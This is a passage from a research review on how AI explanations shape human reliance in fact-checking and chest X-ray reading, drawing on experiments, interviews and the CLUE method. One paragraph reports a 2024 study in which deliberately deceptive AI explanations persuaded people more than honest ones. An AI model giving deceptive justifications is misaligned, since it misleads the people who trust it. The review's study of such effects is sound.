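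With the claims alone, participants were right 59% of the time. Accuracy rose to 74% with the explanation and 73% with the paragraphs, but participants took about one minute per claim with the explanation, compared with two and a half with the paragraphs. This comparison changes when the claims that GPT-3.5 judged correctly are separated from those it got wrong.

| What participants saw | Accuracy when GPT-3.5's verdict was right | Accuracy when it was wrong |
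| --- | --- | --- |
| Claim only | 61% | 49% |
| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation with verdict | 87% | 35% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |
| Paragraphs and explanation with verdict | 87% | 43% |

When GPT-3.5 was wrong, readers of its explanation did worse than people with no help. They accepted the wrong verdict about two thirds of the time, and they spent about as long on these claims as on the others, so they don't seem to have become suspicious. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted Wikipedia, or that they knew nothing about the subject and trusted the model. GPT-3.5's verdicts were right 78% of the time, so participants would have done slightly better by accepting every one.

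Readers who rejected a wrong verdict most often did so because they noticed that the explanation contradicted itself. For example, GPT-3.5 was given the true claim that Charles Evans Hughes died in Massachusetts and was buried in New York. It called the claim false, then explained that he had died in Osterville, Massachusetts, and that his grave was in the Bronx. A reader could see the mistake without knowing who Hughes was. Without such a contradiction, a lay user has little evidence that a verdict is wrong, because a false statement about an unfamiliar person looks the same as a true one.

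These groups were small, and each participant saw only about four claims that the model had got wrong. *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024) reports a much larger experiment, with 1,192 participants and 23,840 observations. It tested explanations that were meant to deceive, whereas GPT-3.5's errors were accidental. Deceptive verdicts persuaded people more when they came with an explanation. The deceptive explanations were also more persuasive than honest ones, perhaps because a writer who doesn't have to stick to the facts can choose whatever best supports the conclusion.

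### Explanations for both sides

The explanations for and against each claim were meant to make readers think before accepting an answer. They raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when the ordinary explanation was wrong, but lowered it from 87% to 73% when that explanation was right. Given how often GPT-3.5 was right, these figures imply an overall accuracy of about 69%, lower than with one explanation.

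Readers often chose the side with the more convincing argument, which is risky because the model could argue well for a falsehood. One false claim was that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in history with 2,326 wins. The explanation supporting the claim repeated that he ranked third, while the one opposing it correctly put him fifth. Someone who didn't follow baseball couldn't tell from the two explanations which rank was right.

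In other cases, the second explanation was useful because the model failed to argue the opposing side. GPT-3.5 sometimes wrote that a claim was true when asked to argue that it was false, and readers took the agreement between the two explanations as a sign of the right answer. Si and colleagues found this kind of reasoning in about 27% of the comments. Readers would not get this clue from a model that could argue either side fluently.

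The experiment also changed two things at once, because the pair of explanations added an opposing argument and left out GPT-3.5's verdict, which the single explanation included. Some of the fall in overreliance may therefore have come from readers having no verdict to copy. To find out how much the opposing argument contributes, researchers would have to show both sides along with the verdict.

### Sources and contradictions

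Chatbots now often add links to their answers, which gives readers another way to check them. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues tested links and explanations, separately and together, in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025). Their 308 participants each answered eight two-choice questions with the help of an invented AI system called Theta. The researchers had written Theta's responses in advance with OpenAI's GPT-4o and taken the links from the AI search engine Perplexity. Theta was right half the time, but participants did not know this.

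The questions were deliberately difficult. In a pilot study, fewer than half of the people answered any given question correctly, which is worse than guessing. So people tended to choose the wrong answers even without an explanation.

| Theta's response | Participants' accuracy when Theta was right | Participants' accuracy when Theta was wrong |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Answer only | 67.2% | 21.8% |
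| Answer and explanation | 78.2% | 17.2% |
| Answer and sources | 73.4% | 31.8% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 79.9% | 23.1% |

Explanations made participants agree with Theta more often, whether it was right or wrong. Participants rated the justifications for right and wrong answers almost identically, at 5.52 and 5.51 out of 7 when there were no sources. They liked responses with explanations much better than bare answers, and liked them equally whether the explanation supported a right or a wrong answer.

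Sources made participants more likely to agree with Theta's right answers and less likely to agree with its wrong ones. Adding an explanation to the sources improved participants' accuracy when Theta was right, but removed most of the sources' benefit when it was wrong. A designer who wants readers to reject as many errors as possible would therefore show sources without an explanation, although participants found those responses less satisfying.

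When links were available, most participants (189 of 308) never opened one, and people clicked on at least one link in only about a quarter of cases. Those who clicked were right 37.0% of the time when Theta was wrong, compared with 24.2% for those who didn't click and 19.5% when Theta offered no links. Clicking may have helped, but the people who chose to click may also have been more careful. Some participants were also influenced by whether an answer had links at all, and 29 wrote that they had rejected an answer because it came without sources.

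The links in this experiment were genuine, relevant and mostly accurate. Kim and colleagues warn that false or irrelevant sources might make an answer look more trustworthy without helping anyone check it.

Contradictions helped readers here, as they had with GPT-3.5. Three of the 12 explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One of Theta's explanations included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but its population figures, about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, put the share at roughly half. When Theta was wrong, participants were right 30.3% of the time with a contradictory explanation and 16.7% with a consistent one. They therefore still agreed with the wrong answer about 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself. The researchers had not planted the contradictions, so some of the difference may come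 from the three questions in which they occurred.

### Longer explanations and greater confidence

Readers may also take a longer explanation as a sign that the answer is right. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people across their experiments to read a model's explanation and estimate the probability that its answer was correct. Participants saw either multiple-choice questions answered by GPT-3.5 or PaLM2, or trivia questions answered by GPT-4o. They could not see the model's confidence, which the researchers calculated from the probabilities it assigned to the possible answers.

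The researchers call the mismatch between the model's confidence in an answer and the reader's confidence in it the calibration gap. In their made-up example, a model gives its chosen answer a 46% chance of being right, while the reader gives it 95%. They also measured the discrimination gap, which is how much better the model's confidence separates right answers from wrong ones than the reader's does. When participants read the models' ordinary explanations, they tended to overestimate how often the models were right. This may partly reflect the choice of questions, because the researchers deliberately included many on which the models had low confidence. The models answered only 50% to 63% of the questions correctly.

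In another experiment, the researchers varied how long the explanations were and how certain they sounded, with three levels of each. Longer explanations made readers more confident even when the answers were no more accurate. The models chose their answers before writing the explanations, so the extra words could not have improved the answers. Readers could easily mistake the length for thoroughness, when it only reflected the model's instructions.

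Kim and colleagues saw something similar on a small scale. Before their main experiment, they watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer questions, then had them repeat the questions with follow-up prompts, such as asking for a step-by-step explanation or for sources. Participants gave the same final answer in 44 of 47 cases. Their confidence rose in 19 cases and fell in 8. Some of the increase was reasonable, since people had checked sources, but participants also gave other reasons, such as receiving more information or seeing ChatGPT repeat its answer.

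The wording of an explanation can also lower readers' confidence when it should be lower. Steyvers and colleagues began explanations with phrases expressing low, medium or high confidence. When these phrases matched the model's own confidence, both the calibration gap and the discrimination gap narrowed. This result looks more encouraging than the one for the uncertainty explanations about windmills, but the readers' tasks were different. Here, participants could judge the model's confidence only from phrases such as "I'm not sure", while readers of the uncertainty explanations already had a percentage and had to work out how particular phrases had affected it. For a lay user, a short, accurate warning may be more useful than an explanation of why the model is uncertain.

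### The effort of checking

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people decide whether to check an AI's answer by weighing the effort of checking against what they gain from a right answer. A reader can do the task alone, use the explanation to check the answer, or accept the answer without further work. If checking with the explanation takes about as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer unchecked. An explanation should reduce overreliance when it makes checking much easier than doing the task alone.

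Earlier experiments had mostly used explanations that saved little effort. For example, checking a written explanation of an answer about a passage can take about as much work as reading the passage and answering the question yourself. To vary the effort, the researchers had people find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. They ran five studies with 731 participants in all.

On easy mazes, people accepted wrong answers equally often with and without an explanation. On harder mazes, explanations reduced overreliance, and easier-to-understand ones reduced it more. Written explanations did worse than highlights. This fits the theory, because readers have to turn written directions into moves before comparing them with the maze. Overreliance also fell when participants could earn more money for a correct answer. These results are evidence against the view that explanations inevitably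 make people overrely.

The maze results may not fully apply to factual claims. A person can check a route using only the maze. An explanation of a factual claim can be consistent and easy to read but still contain a false date, which the reader can find only by checking another source. Simplifying such an explanation reduces the effort of reading it but not of checking whether it is true.

Still, effort helps explain why the fact-checking experiments differ. Participants could detect the contradiction about Brazil with a rough division. Warren and colleagues put two short evidence documents one click away, and most participants read them. The links in Theta's responses led to whole web pages, and most people didn't open them. Participants may also have worked harder in the fact-checking task because they imagined they were about to publish an assessment.

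Effort does not explain everything, though. When Si and colleagues showed participants ten Wikipedia paragraphs along with the explanation, they spent 2.7 minutes on each claim, slightly longer than participants with only the paragraphs, so they evidently did some checking. Yet when the explanation was wrong, they were right only 43% of the time, compared with 54% for those with only the paragraphs. The groups were small, but the explanation may have influenced how people read the evidence. Si and colleagues say in their introduction that adding the paragraphs significantly reduced overreliance, but when they tested this, they found no significant improvement over the explanation alone.

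Some readers may also trust an explanation because they mistake it for an account of the model's reasoning. In the smaller study by Kim and colleagues, nine of the 16 people who used ChatGPT thought its responses at least partly described how it had reached its answers, while some participants with technical knowledge firmly disagreed.

### Explanations that improved detection

In *Designing Effective AI Explanations for Misinformation Detection*, Gong, Liu and colleagues (2025) found that explanations had a more positive effect when they covered both a claim's content and its social context. The content part described features of the wording, such as emotional or subjective language, and the social part described the context in which the claim had spread, such as who had made it and how people had shared or responded to it. The researchers used a language model to write both parts for claims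 from the fact-checking organisation PolitiFact.

In the first study, on claims about COVID-19, people identified misinformation better when they read content and social explanations that agreed than when they read only one kind. When the two disagreed, participants did no better than with no explanation. A second study, with different participants, again found that explanations that agreed helped, for both COVID-19 and political claims.

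The second explanation helped here because it added information that the claim didn't contain. A reader cannot tell from a sentence alone whether it came from a trusted health forum or an anonymous account. By contrast, GPT-3.5's explanations for and against a claim were based on the same Wikipedia paragraphs, and readers still had to work out which explanation had used them correctly. Two explanations that agree can also share an error, so their agreement is useful evidence only if their reasons are fairly independent.

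Disagreement had a similar effect to arguments for both sides. It led some people to examine the explanations and look for more evidence, while others accepted whichever explanation supported what they already believed. Gong and colleagues found that the order of the two explanations affected accuracy for claims about COVID-19 but not for political ones. A format that works for one subject may therefore need testing again on another.

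### More accurate models

The models in these experiments are older and weaker than those people use in 2026. Explanations led readers to accept more wrong answers from both GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o, which is some evidence that the main finding is not specific to one model. The size of the effect is harder to predict, because a stronger model makes fewer mistakes but may also justify them better. If it contradicts itself less often, readers will lose the clue they used most to reject GPT-3.5's wrong verdicts.

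The kind of help that gives readers the highest average accuracy also depends on how often the model is right. In the GPT-3.5 results, readers are more accurate on average with an explanation than with the Wikipedia paragraphs if the model is right more than about 70% of the time. In the Theta results, adding an explanation to the sources improves average accuracy if the system is right more than about 57% of the time. These thresholds assume that readers react to right and wrong explanations as they did in the experiments, and the underlying differences are uncertain.

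At the rates found with GPT-3.5, readers checking a model that is right 95% of the time would be accurate about 84% of the time with an explanation and 78% with the paragraphs. Both are lower than the 95% they would get by accepting every answer, because readers also reject some correct answers. But with the explanation they would catch only about a third of the model's errors, compared with just over half with the paragraphs.

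## Professional fact-checkers and what they ask of an explanation

Unlike the crowdworkers in these experiments, who only had to judge claims, professional fact-checkers have to publish their verdicts with enough evidence to convince strangers. For *Show Me the Work*, Warren, Shklovski and Augenstein (2025) interviewed ten fact-checkers and investigative journalists from five continents in June and July 2024 to find out what they want from AI tools. The participants had two to twelve years' experience. In interviews of about an hour, they described a claim they had recently worked on, the tools they used and what they needed those tools to explain.

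Fact-checkers are experts in finding and weighing evidence, but often not in the subject of the claim. One participant described asking environmental experts whether a number was realistic. An explanation therefore has to help fact-checkers check a claim about a subject they may know little about. Warren and colleagues found that fact-checkers wanted different things explained at different stages of their work.

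| Stage | What AI tools do | What fact-checkers need explained |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Finding claims | Monitor social media, filter and rank claims | Search keywords, features that made a claim stand out |
| Retrieving evidence | Search for information, locate photographs, detect automated accounts | Terms searched, sources checked, relevance and credibility of the evidence |
| Deciding a verdict | Detect misinformation and AI-generated media | Evidence used, path of reasoning, sources of uncertainty |
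| Communicating the verdict | Edit, summarise and draft text | Terms searched, steps for repeating the check, detail suited to the verdict and context |

### Finding claims and retrieving evidence

Most participants did not much care how claim-finding tools worked. Fact-checkers can ignore useless suggestions, and other tools may find claims that one tool misses. A Nigerian journalist thought that a tool for monitoring live debates picked out sentences containing figures or words such as "highest" and "best". His own theory is incomplete and may be wrong, but it helped him use the tool.

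The same journalist wanted much more from a system that gives verdicts. He was one of eight participants who said its explanations must provide the sources, and one of seven who wanted to know about the system's origins, especially its training data. How much explanation he wanted depended on the system, because a mistake in a verdict would be worse for him than a mistake in a list of suggestions.

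Warren and colleagues warn that claim-finding tools could add to existing biases in which claims get checked. Although fact-checkers can dismiss a bad suggestion, they can't question the omission of a claim the tool never shows them.

Participants looked for primary sources of evidence, such as court documents, official statistics and original videos. A Ukrainian journalist avoided citing news articles because "media will provide interpretation". Automated systems, however, tend to use news articles, Wikipedia or existing fact-checks, which are easier for them to process. Even a clear explanation of how a system used these sources would not make them acceptable to these readers.

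Participants accepted fairly brief explanations at this stage, as long as they could check them. An American journalist said she would click through to every source to check that the AI had reported it accurately. Participants also wanted to know why a document was relevant and which part of it mattered. Six described bad experiences with using chatbots to find evidence. One of them still found ChatGPT useful for asking questions about source documents he had uploaded himself.

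When the evidence is not public, fact-checkers contact officials or academics. Warren and colleagues argue that an automated system should recognise such cases and explain what is missing. This is more useful to fact-checkers than a fluent explanation that leaves out the gap, because they then know what to look for next.

### Deciding a verdict

Participants were most sceptical of AI tools that decide whether a claim is true, and wanted the most detailed explanations from them. They wanted to see how specific pieces of evidence led to the verdict. For example, a Polish fact-checker wanted a tool for detecting manipulated video to give her the exact times and frames where something looked wrong, so that she could examine them herself and show them to her readers.

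The fact-checkers also wanted to know what steps the system had taken to check a claim, explained without machine-learning jargon. The developers of one tool had provided a 20-page academic paper on its methods, but the American journalist could not understand it. She would have preferred to know which tweets the tool had searched, over what period and with which keywords.

Fact-checkers found percentages of certainty hard to interpret. "What does 65 versus 74 confidence mean?" asked one participant. Another said that a bare figure of 70% would make him more sceptical, but that he would welcome a reason for the doubt, such as that a report was by a scientist who had often had to retract papers. Percentages could still influence people. An Indian fact-checker who was about 50% sure that something was AI-generated became more confident when a tool agreed with him.

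Several fact-checkers struggled to fully explain how they reached their own verdicts and referred to instinct or years of experience. Their organisations compensate by having colleagues and editors check the work. One participant had repeated a fact-check about seven times as a story went through new drafts, and another worked in a team where everyone had to agree before publication. An explanation that shows the evidence lets fact-checkers check a model's verdict in the same way.

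### Replicability and faithfulness

When fact-checkers publish a verdict, they try to make the check replicable by readers. A Polish participant described telling readers which website to open, which database to use and which page to read. Some participants chose free tools over paid ones partly so that readers could use them too.

The detail fact-checkers give depends on the verdict. For a false claim, they explain why it is false and where the error came from, and give the correct information. A half-true claim needs more context and usually a longer explanation. Some participants had abandoned claims they could not verify, while others published the available evidence and let readers decide. Warren and colleagues point out that automated systems tend to give the same type of explanation in every case.

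One participant said that "research can be chaotic", but that the article must proceed step by step, so the published explanation also leaves out some of the searching. It is not a fully faithful record of how the fact-checker reached the verdict, but readers can still use it to test whether the evidence supports the verdict.

A model's explanation could help a fact-checker test a single verdict even if the model had not followed the steps described. But if the model had relied on something else, such as the style of the claim, the explanation would not help the fact-checker predict when the model might fail next.

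Nine of the ten participants raised replicability, and nine raised verifiability, the ability to check whether the evidence was suitable and supported the verdict. Eight wanted explanations of uncertainty. The paper's table of themes lists only three who raised faithfulness, though its text describes the views of four. Three of those four would have liked an easily understood explanation even if it did not match the system's inner workings. The fourth worried that a system might invent its method.

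These counts probably understate how much faithfulness matters to fact-checkers. Nine participants wanted explanations of a system's process, and a list of searches the system never made would explain that process poorly. The counts also depend partly on the questions. The researchers began asking about confidence scores after noticing that participants were sensitive to them, which may have raised the number who mentioned uncertainty.

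Warren and colleagues interviewed only ten people, all in English, although the profession is also small, with 439 independent projects worldwide in May 2024. They report that no new themes appeared after the eighth interview, which is some evidence that they covered the range of needs but little evidence of how common each need is. They conclude that explanations for fact-checkers should not sacrifice the details needed to verify and repeat a check, whereas doctors often ask for brevity. The interviews are good evidence that fact-checkers want those details, but not that having them leads to better verdicts.

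### Explaining where the uncertainty comes from

*Explaining Sources of Uncertainty in Automated Fact-Checking* (Sun, Warren and colleagues, 2025) presents CLUE, a method that addresses one of these needs. Given a claim and two or three pieces of evidence, CLUE helps a model explain which agreements and conflicts in the evidence affected its certainty.

CLUE first measures the model's uncertainty. The model gives a probability to each of three labels: the evidence supports the claim, refutes it, or does neither. CLUE then calculates the entropy of these probabilities:

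u = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

Here P(y) is the probability of label y, and the sum covers all three labels. The entropy is zero if one label has all the probability and highest if each has a third. With natural logarithms, probabilities of 90%, 5% and 5% give an entropy of about 0.39, while three equal probabilities give 1.10.

CLUE next finds phrases that the model connected when choosing its label. Language models contain many attention heads, components that control how much the model draws on one word when processing another. CLUE selects the head in the final layer that matters most to the answer. For each pair of words from two different texts, such as the claim and the first piece of evidence, it averages the attention in both directions. A clustering algorithm then groups the strongly connected words, and neighbouring words in a group form a phrase. This produces pairs of phrases, with an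 importance score for each pair.

GPT-4o then labels each pair as agreeing, disagreeing or unrelated. CLUE puts the three highest-scoring pairs into the original model's instructions and asks the model to give a verdict and explain how these relations affected its confidence.

A second version of CLUE also changes the model's attention while it writes, to steer it towards discussing the chosen phrases. The researchers identified the 100 attention heads that most affected the model's uncertainty by switching off one head at a time and measuring the change in entropy. In these heads, this version multiplies the attention to all words outside the chosen phrases by 0.01 and rescales the weights.

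Suppose, as an invented example, that the claim is "vitamin D supplements prevent flu". One trial found fewer infections among people who took them, and another found no difference. CLUE might pair "prevent flu" with "fewer infections" as an agreement, and "fewer infections" with "no difference" as a conflict. The model could then explain that the first trial supports the claim but the second makes it less certain. This explanation would give a fact-checker a reason to compare the two trials, whereas a confidence score of 60% would show only that the model was uncertain.

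CLUE covers only part of what the fact-checkers wanted. It explains uncertainty that comes from agreement and conflict in the evidence, but not from missing evidence or gaps in the model's knowledge. It has no step for judging sources, so it would not detect that a report's author had often retracted papers. It also cannot provide the search terms, because someone else has to find the evidence first.

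### How well the method works

Sun and colleagues tested CLUE on three open models, using 600 claims from each of two collections, one about health and one closer to everyday fact-checking. They compared CLUE with a prompt that asked the model to point out supporting or conflicting phrases but did not supply any.

To test faithfulness, they inserted a random adjective or adverb into the text and measured how much the model's uncertainty (entropy) changed. They then checked whether the explanation mentioned the new word. Faithful explanations should mention a word more often when it changes the uncertainty a lot than when it barely changes it. The researchers expressed this relationship as a correlation, which ranges from −1 to 1.

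| Measure | Ordinary prompt | CLUE | CLUE with attention steering |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faithfulness to uncertainty | −0.130 to −0.028 | 0.005 to 0.089 | 0.020 to 0.102 |
| Explanations that fit the model's verdict | 53% to 74% | 61% to 82% | 68% to 85% |
| Supplied phrase pairs mentioned | Not applicable | 8% to 34% | 15% to 44% |

The ranges cover the three models and two collections. The ordinary prompt had a negative correlation in every case, so its explanations tended to mention the less influential words. CLUE reversed this, but even its best correlation, 0.102, is weak. At that level, changes in uncertainty account for only about 1% (the correlation squared) of the variation in whether the explanation mentions a word. CLUE's explanations were more faithful than the ordinary prompt's, but still a poor guide to what affected the model's uncertainty. Even with attention steering,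 they left out more than half of the phrase pairs supplied.

A second language model judged whether each explanation fitted the verdict. This measure says nothing about whether the verdict is right.

Sun and colleagues also examined 150 phrase pairs by hand. In 35, at least one phrase was incomplete or too vague, such as "D" instead of "vitamin D". GPT-4o labelled 129 pairs correctly, and 13 of the 21 mislabelled pairs appeared in the final explanations. The uncertainty explanation about windmills had a similar weakness in its clipped headline. A fact-checker who opened the source would probably notice the problem, but checking would take extra time.

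Twelve crowdworkers ranked three explanations for each of 40 claims. One explanation came from the ordinary prompt and the other two from the two versions of CLUE, so random rankings would have put a CLUE explanation first 67% of the time. A CLUE explanation came first 73% of the time for helpfulness and 68% for overall quality. The researchers still present this as a clear preference for CLUE, since the ordinary prompt came first only about half as often or less.

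The result for overall quality is almost exactly what chance would produce, and the result for helpfulness is only a little better. CLUE did best on avoiding irrelevant or repeated information, at 76%. Sun and colleagues report that each version also ranked above the ordinary prompt separately, but that agreement between participants was moderate to low. Participants slightly preferred the version without attention steering overall, although the version with steering was more faithful.

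None of the participants took part as a professional fact-checker, and they only ranked the explanations. In the later experiment with 208 crowdworkers, uncertainty explanations did not significantly change reliance. Sun and colleagues say studies of professional fact-checkers at work are still needed to learn how such explanations affect speed, error detection and trust.

### Journalists and crowdworkers compared

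Schmitt, Villa-Arenas and colleagues (2024), in *The Role of Explainability in Collaborative Human-AI Disinformation Detection*, gave the same explanations to 27 journalists, as experts, and 406 crowdworkers, as lay users. Participants judged each of eight news items before and after seeing a simulated AI system's rating of the item's truthfulness. The researchers made two of the ratings wrong.

One group saw only the rating. Another also saw highlighted passages and a score for how easy the text was to read. The third saw the rating with a free-text explanation. People wrote these explanations, drawing on material from fact-checking websites, to represent what a very good system might produce. The study therefore tests prose explanations, but not the quality of those that language models write.

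Across all groups, crowdworkers' accuracy rose from 73% to 82% after they saw the system's output, while journalists' accuracy rose from 88% to 89%. The system alone was right 75% of the time. Schmitt and colleagues conclude that free-text explanations improved lay users' performance, bringing it close to that of journalists, but did not affect experts' performance.

The evidence for this conclusion is weaker than it sounds. The rise to 82% includes people who saw only the rating, so it does not measure the effect of the explanations. Crowdworkers and journalists did not differ significantly when they read free-text explanations (p = 0.32), but they also did not differ significantly when they saw only the rating (p = 0.06). They differed significantly only when they saw highlights.

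Each group also had very few journalists. The text gives 8, 9 and 10 for the three versions, while a table gives 10, 7 and 10. With such small groups, the study could miss even a fairly large effect. The journalists also had little room to improve, since 88% is about seven right answers out of eight. Harder items might have shown whether explanations help experts when they are unsure.

The two news items that the system rated wrongly give more reason to think that expertise matters. Both audiences followed the system less on these items than on the others, and journalists followed it much less than crowdworkers did. But both became less accurate on these items after seeing the system's output, so the journalists' training did not fully protect them. Schmitt and colleagues say free-text explanations led to blind trust, especially among crowdworkers. However, their analysis of the wrong ratings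 compares types of news item across all three versions, so it can't show how much the explanations contributed.

*Beyond Transparency* (Schmitt, Bezzaoui and colleagues, 2025) reports further results, apparently from the same experiment, since many of the counts and test statistics match. With free-text explanations, median accuracy was higher for both audiences, but individual results varied more. When participants described how they judged whether news was reliable, about 69% of the answers mentioned the source's reputation and credibility. Non-professionals therefore also want to know where information comes from, but fact-checkers want to be able to trace and repeat the whole check as well.

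Although journalists in the 2024 study rated the system's explanations as significantly more useful when these included highlights or free text than when they gave only the rating, the journalists' overall accuracy barely changed. This is a reason for caution about the interviews, because experts may value an explanation that does not improve their decisions. But the explanations in the experiment mainly justified a rating. The experiment did not test what the fact-checkers had asked for, an account of the searches, sources and reasoning that they could follow and repeat.

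## Doctors and medical students reading X-rays with AI explanations

The journalists who judged news items followed the system's wrong ratings less often than crowdworkers did, but both groups became less accurate on those items. Medicine gives a stronger test of whether training protects readers from an AI's mistakes, because doctors learn to read the same evidence the AI uses. For *Fool Me Once?* (2024), Kayser, Menzat and colleagues asked 85 doctors and medical students to check an AI system's findings on chest X-rays. All had been trained to read chest X-rays and had passed a short test, but none was a specialist radiologist. The researchers wanted people who knew enough to disagree with the AI but were still likely to use its help.

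The AI was a vision-language model, which takes in an image and produces text. The researchers had trained it on X-rays and on explanations from radiologists' routine reports. It first chose a finding, such as pneumonia, and then wrote an explanation based on the image and that finding. It had learned from the reports to mention the location, size and severity of what it described, and to sound as certain or as cautious as a radiologist would.

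### The design of the experiment

Each participant judged 80 X-rays, 20 in each of four conditions. Every X-ray came with a note about the patient and one finding suggested by the AI. The first condition had no explanation, and the other three added a heat map, a written explanation or both. The heat map coloured the regions of the image that contributed most to the AI's suggestion. Participants answered that the finding was not present, maybe present or definitely present, and rated how useful the explanation was.

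Kayser and colleagues told participants that each condition used a different AI, so that their opinion of one would not carry over to the next, but the same model made all the suggestions. The researchers chose X-rays for which 70% of the suggestions were right, so a participant who always agreed would have scored 70%.

Before the experiment, three experienced radiologists judged whether each suggestion was right and rated each explanation from 1 to 7 for how much correct information it contained. If the suggestion was wrong, they rated how well the explanation identified X-ray features that would be relevant to the suggested finding. An explanation could therefore get a high rating even if it supported a wrong suggestion. Because the radiologists compared each explanation with the X-ray, not with the model's process or the reader's opinion, their ratings measure neither faithfulness nor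 plausibility.

The radiologists agreed only moderately on which findings were present, with kappa scores of 0.45 to 0.50 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). All their disagreements on the chosen X-rays involved a "maybe", so some answers that counted as mistakes were debatable.

### Right and wrong advice, good and bad explanations

Kayser and colleagues grouped the explanations by whether they were rated above or below the median and whether the AI's suggestion was right. They illustrate each of the four groups with a case from the experiment.

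| Combination | AI's suggestion | Explanation's rating | Case | What happened |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Revealing | Wrong | Low | Atelectasis (partial collapse of a lung) | The poor explanation helped participants notice the mistake |
| Confusing | Right | Low | Aspiration (food or liquid in the lungs) | Participants did worse than without an explanation |
| Misleading | Wrong | High | Alveolar haemorrhage (bleeding into the air sacs) | The explanation led participants to agree with the mistake |
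| Convincing | Right | High | Pneumonia | Participants were very accurate, especially with text |

Kayser and colleagues call an explanation "misleading" only when the answer is wrong but the explanation's details are mostly correct. Kunz and Kuhlmann's broader use of the word would also cover the revealing explanations. For example, a misleading explanation in the narrower sense might accurately describe hazy patches in both lungs that would fit a haemorrhage, when the patches have another cause. A doctor who checks the description against the image will find that it matches.

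The distinction helps explain why some wrong explanations are easier to reject than others. Lay users caught GPT-3.5's mistakes mostly when an explanation contradicted itself. Doctors can also catch mistakes by comparing the explanation with the X-ray, but this works much better for revealing explanations than for misleading ones.

### Effects on accuracy

Across all the X-rays, participants were about equally accurate in the four conditions, with no significant differences. Differences appeared when the researchers separated the X-rays by whether the AI was right and how correct the explanation was. They estimated these differences with a statistical model that accounted for each participant's skill and each image's difficulty.

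| X-rays | Differences between conditions |
| --- | --- |
| AI wrong | Text 7.3 points less accurate than text with heat map, and 6.2 less than heat map alone |
| AI wrong, explanation rated high (misleading) | Participants 10.1% more likely to agree with the AI when reading text than with no explanation |
| AI right, explanation rated low (confusing) | Text 6.6 points more accurate than heat map, and 5.7 more than text with heat map |
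| Revealing and convincing together | Text with heat map 6.3 points more accurate than no explanation, 7.1 more than text and 4.5 more than heat map |
| Confusing and misleading together | Heat map 4.9 points less accurate than no explanation, and text with heat map 3.9 less (p = 0.06) |

For revealing and convincing explanations together, estimated accuracy was 76.5% with text alone. The differences in the table imply about 84% with both text and heat map, 79% with the heat map alone and 77% with no explanation. In another passage, the gain from text with a heat map over no explanation is 4.3 points instead of 6.3, which would put accuracy with no explanation nearer 79%.

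Reading text explanations alone made participants more inclined to accept the AI's suggestion, whether or not it was right. They agreed with the AI 67.3% of the time, compared with an average of 63.8% in the other conditions. This extra agreement helped when the AI was right but its explanation was poor, and hurt when the AI was wrong. Text did not make participants worse at reading X-rays in general.

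Kayser and colleagues conclude that text alone leads to "severe overreliance", which is a stronger claim than their results support. Across all wrong suggestions, they report significant differences only between text and the two conditions with a heat map. Their evidence that text is worse than no explanation comes from the misleading explanations. Only 24 of the 80 X-rays had wrong suggestions, and most of those came with low-rated explanations, so few X-rays can have had misleading ones. Some effects also lost significance when the researchers corrected for the number of comparisons, but the benefit of combining text with a heat map remained significant for the revealing and convincing explanations.

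### Why a heat map might help

Kayser and colleagues suggest that text persuaded participants because it sounds assertive and human. It may also have persuaded them because the model wrote each explanation to fit a finding it had already chosen, in the language they were used to reading in radiologists' reports. If it chose pneumonia, it would describe evidence for pneumonia even where there was none.

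A heat map makes some mistakes easy to see. If the AI suggests pneumonia and the map highlights the patient's shoulder, something is probably wrong. A reader who has both a heat map and a text explanation can also check whether the text describes the highlighted region. This check seems to have taken little effort, since participants spent 43.1 seconds on each X-ray with both and 42.8 seconds with text alone. That fits the idea that explanations reduce overreliance when they make an answer easier to check.

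The experiment did not test these reasons directly, and its usefulness ratings support them only in part. When participants correctly rejected a suggestion, they rated heat maps as more useful the less correct the maps were, presumably because a nonsensical map had helped them notice the mistake. Ratings of text showed no such pattern, but neither did ratings of text with a heat map, so participants may have used the two together in some other way.

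Heat maps can also mislead when they look right. Participants did worse with a heat map than with no explanation when the heat map and the AI's suggestion differed in quality. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites another randomised experiment, by Jabbour and colleagues, in which systematically biased AI recommendations made clinicians less accurate and visual explanations did not remove the harm. Adding a picture to the text may reduce overreliance, but clinicians still need to be able to tell whether the picture supports the diagnosis.

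### The explanations people liked

Participants preferred explanations with words. When they ranked the four conditions from best (1) to worst (4), text alone had an average rank of 1.85 and text with a heat map 2.05. Having no explanation averaged 2.98, and the heat map alone came last at 3.11, with about 7% of participants ranking it first. Participants also thought the AI with heat maps was 17% less accurate than the one with text, although the two were equally accurate.

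Participants liked text more than heat maps, even though the radiologists had generally rated the text as less correct. They were also worse at rejecting wrong suggestions when they read text. A hospital that chose an explanation format based on its doctors' preferences could easily choose text alone.

Ratings of individual explanations were somewhat more informative. Participants rated explanations as more useful when they went on to answer correctly, about equally so for all three kinds of explanation. But they also gave higher ratings when they agreed with the AI, and this difference was larger for text than for heat maps. They may have rated explanations as useful partly because the explanations supported a conclusion they had accepted.

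### How much expertise protects

Kayser and colleagues found that doctors and medical students who could read X-rays still followed persuasive text. All the participants had training, so the experiment can't show how much training helped. In the statistical model, the X-rays varied much more in difficulty (variance 0.295) than the participants did in skill (0.059), so accuracy depended more on the X-ray than on the person reading it. This comparison covers accuracy in general, not resistance to bad advice.

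*Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays* (Gaube, Suresh and colleagues, 2023) compared radiologists with doctors in internal and emergency medicine. The 222 participants received diagnostic advice on chest X-rays, with or without marks showing where the problem was. The marks raised the non-radiologists' accuracy by 5.66% (p = 0.042) and the radiologists' by 3.41% (p = 0.120). With marks, the non-radiologists did about as well as the radiologists.

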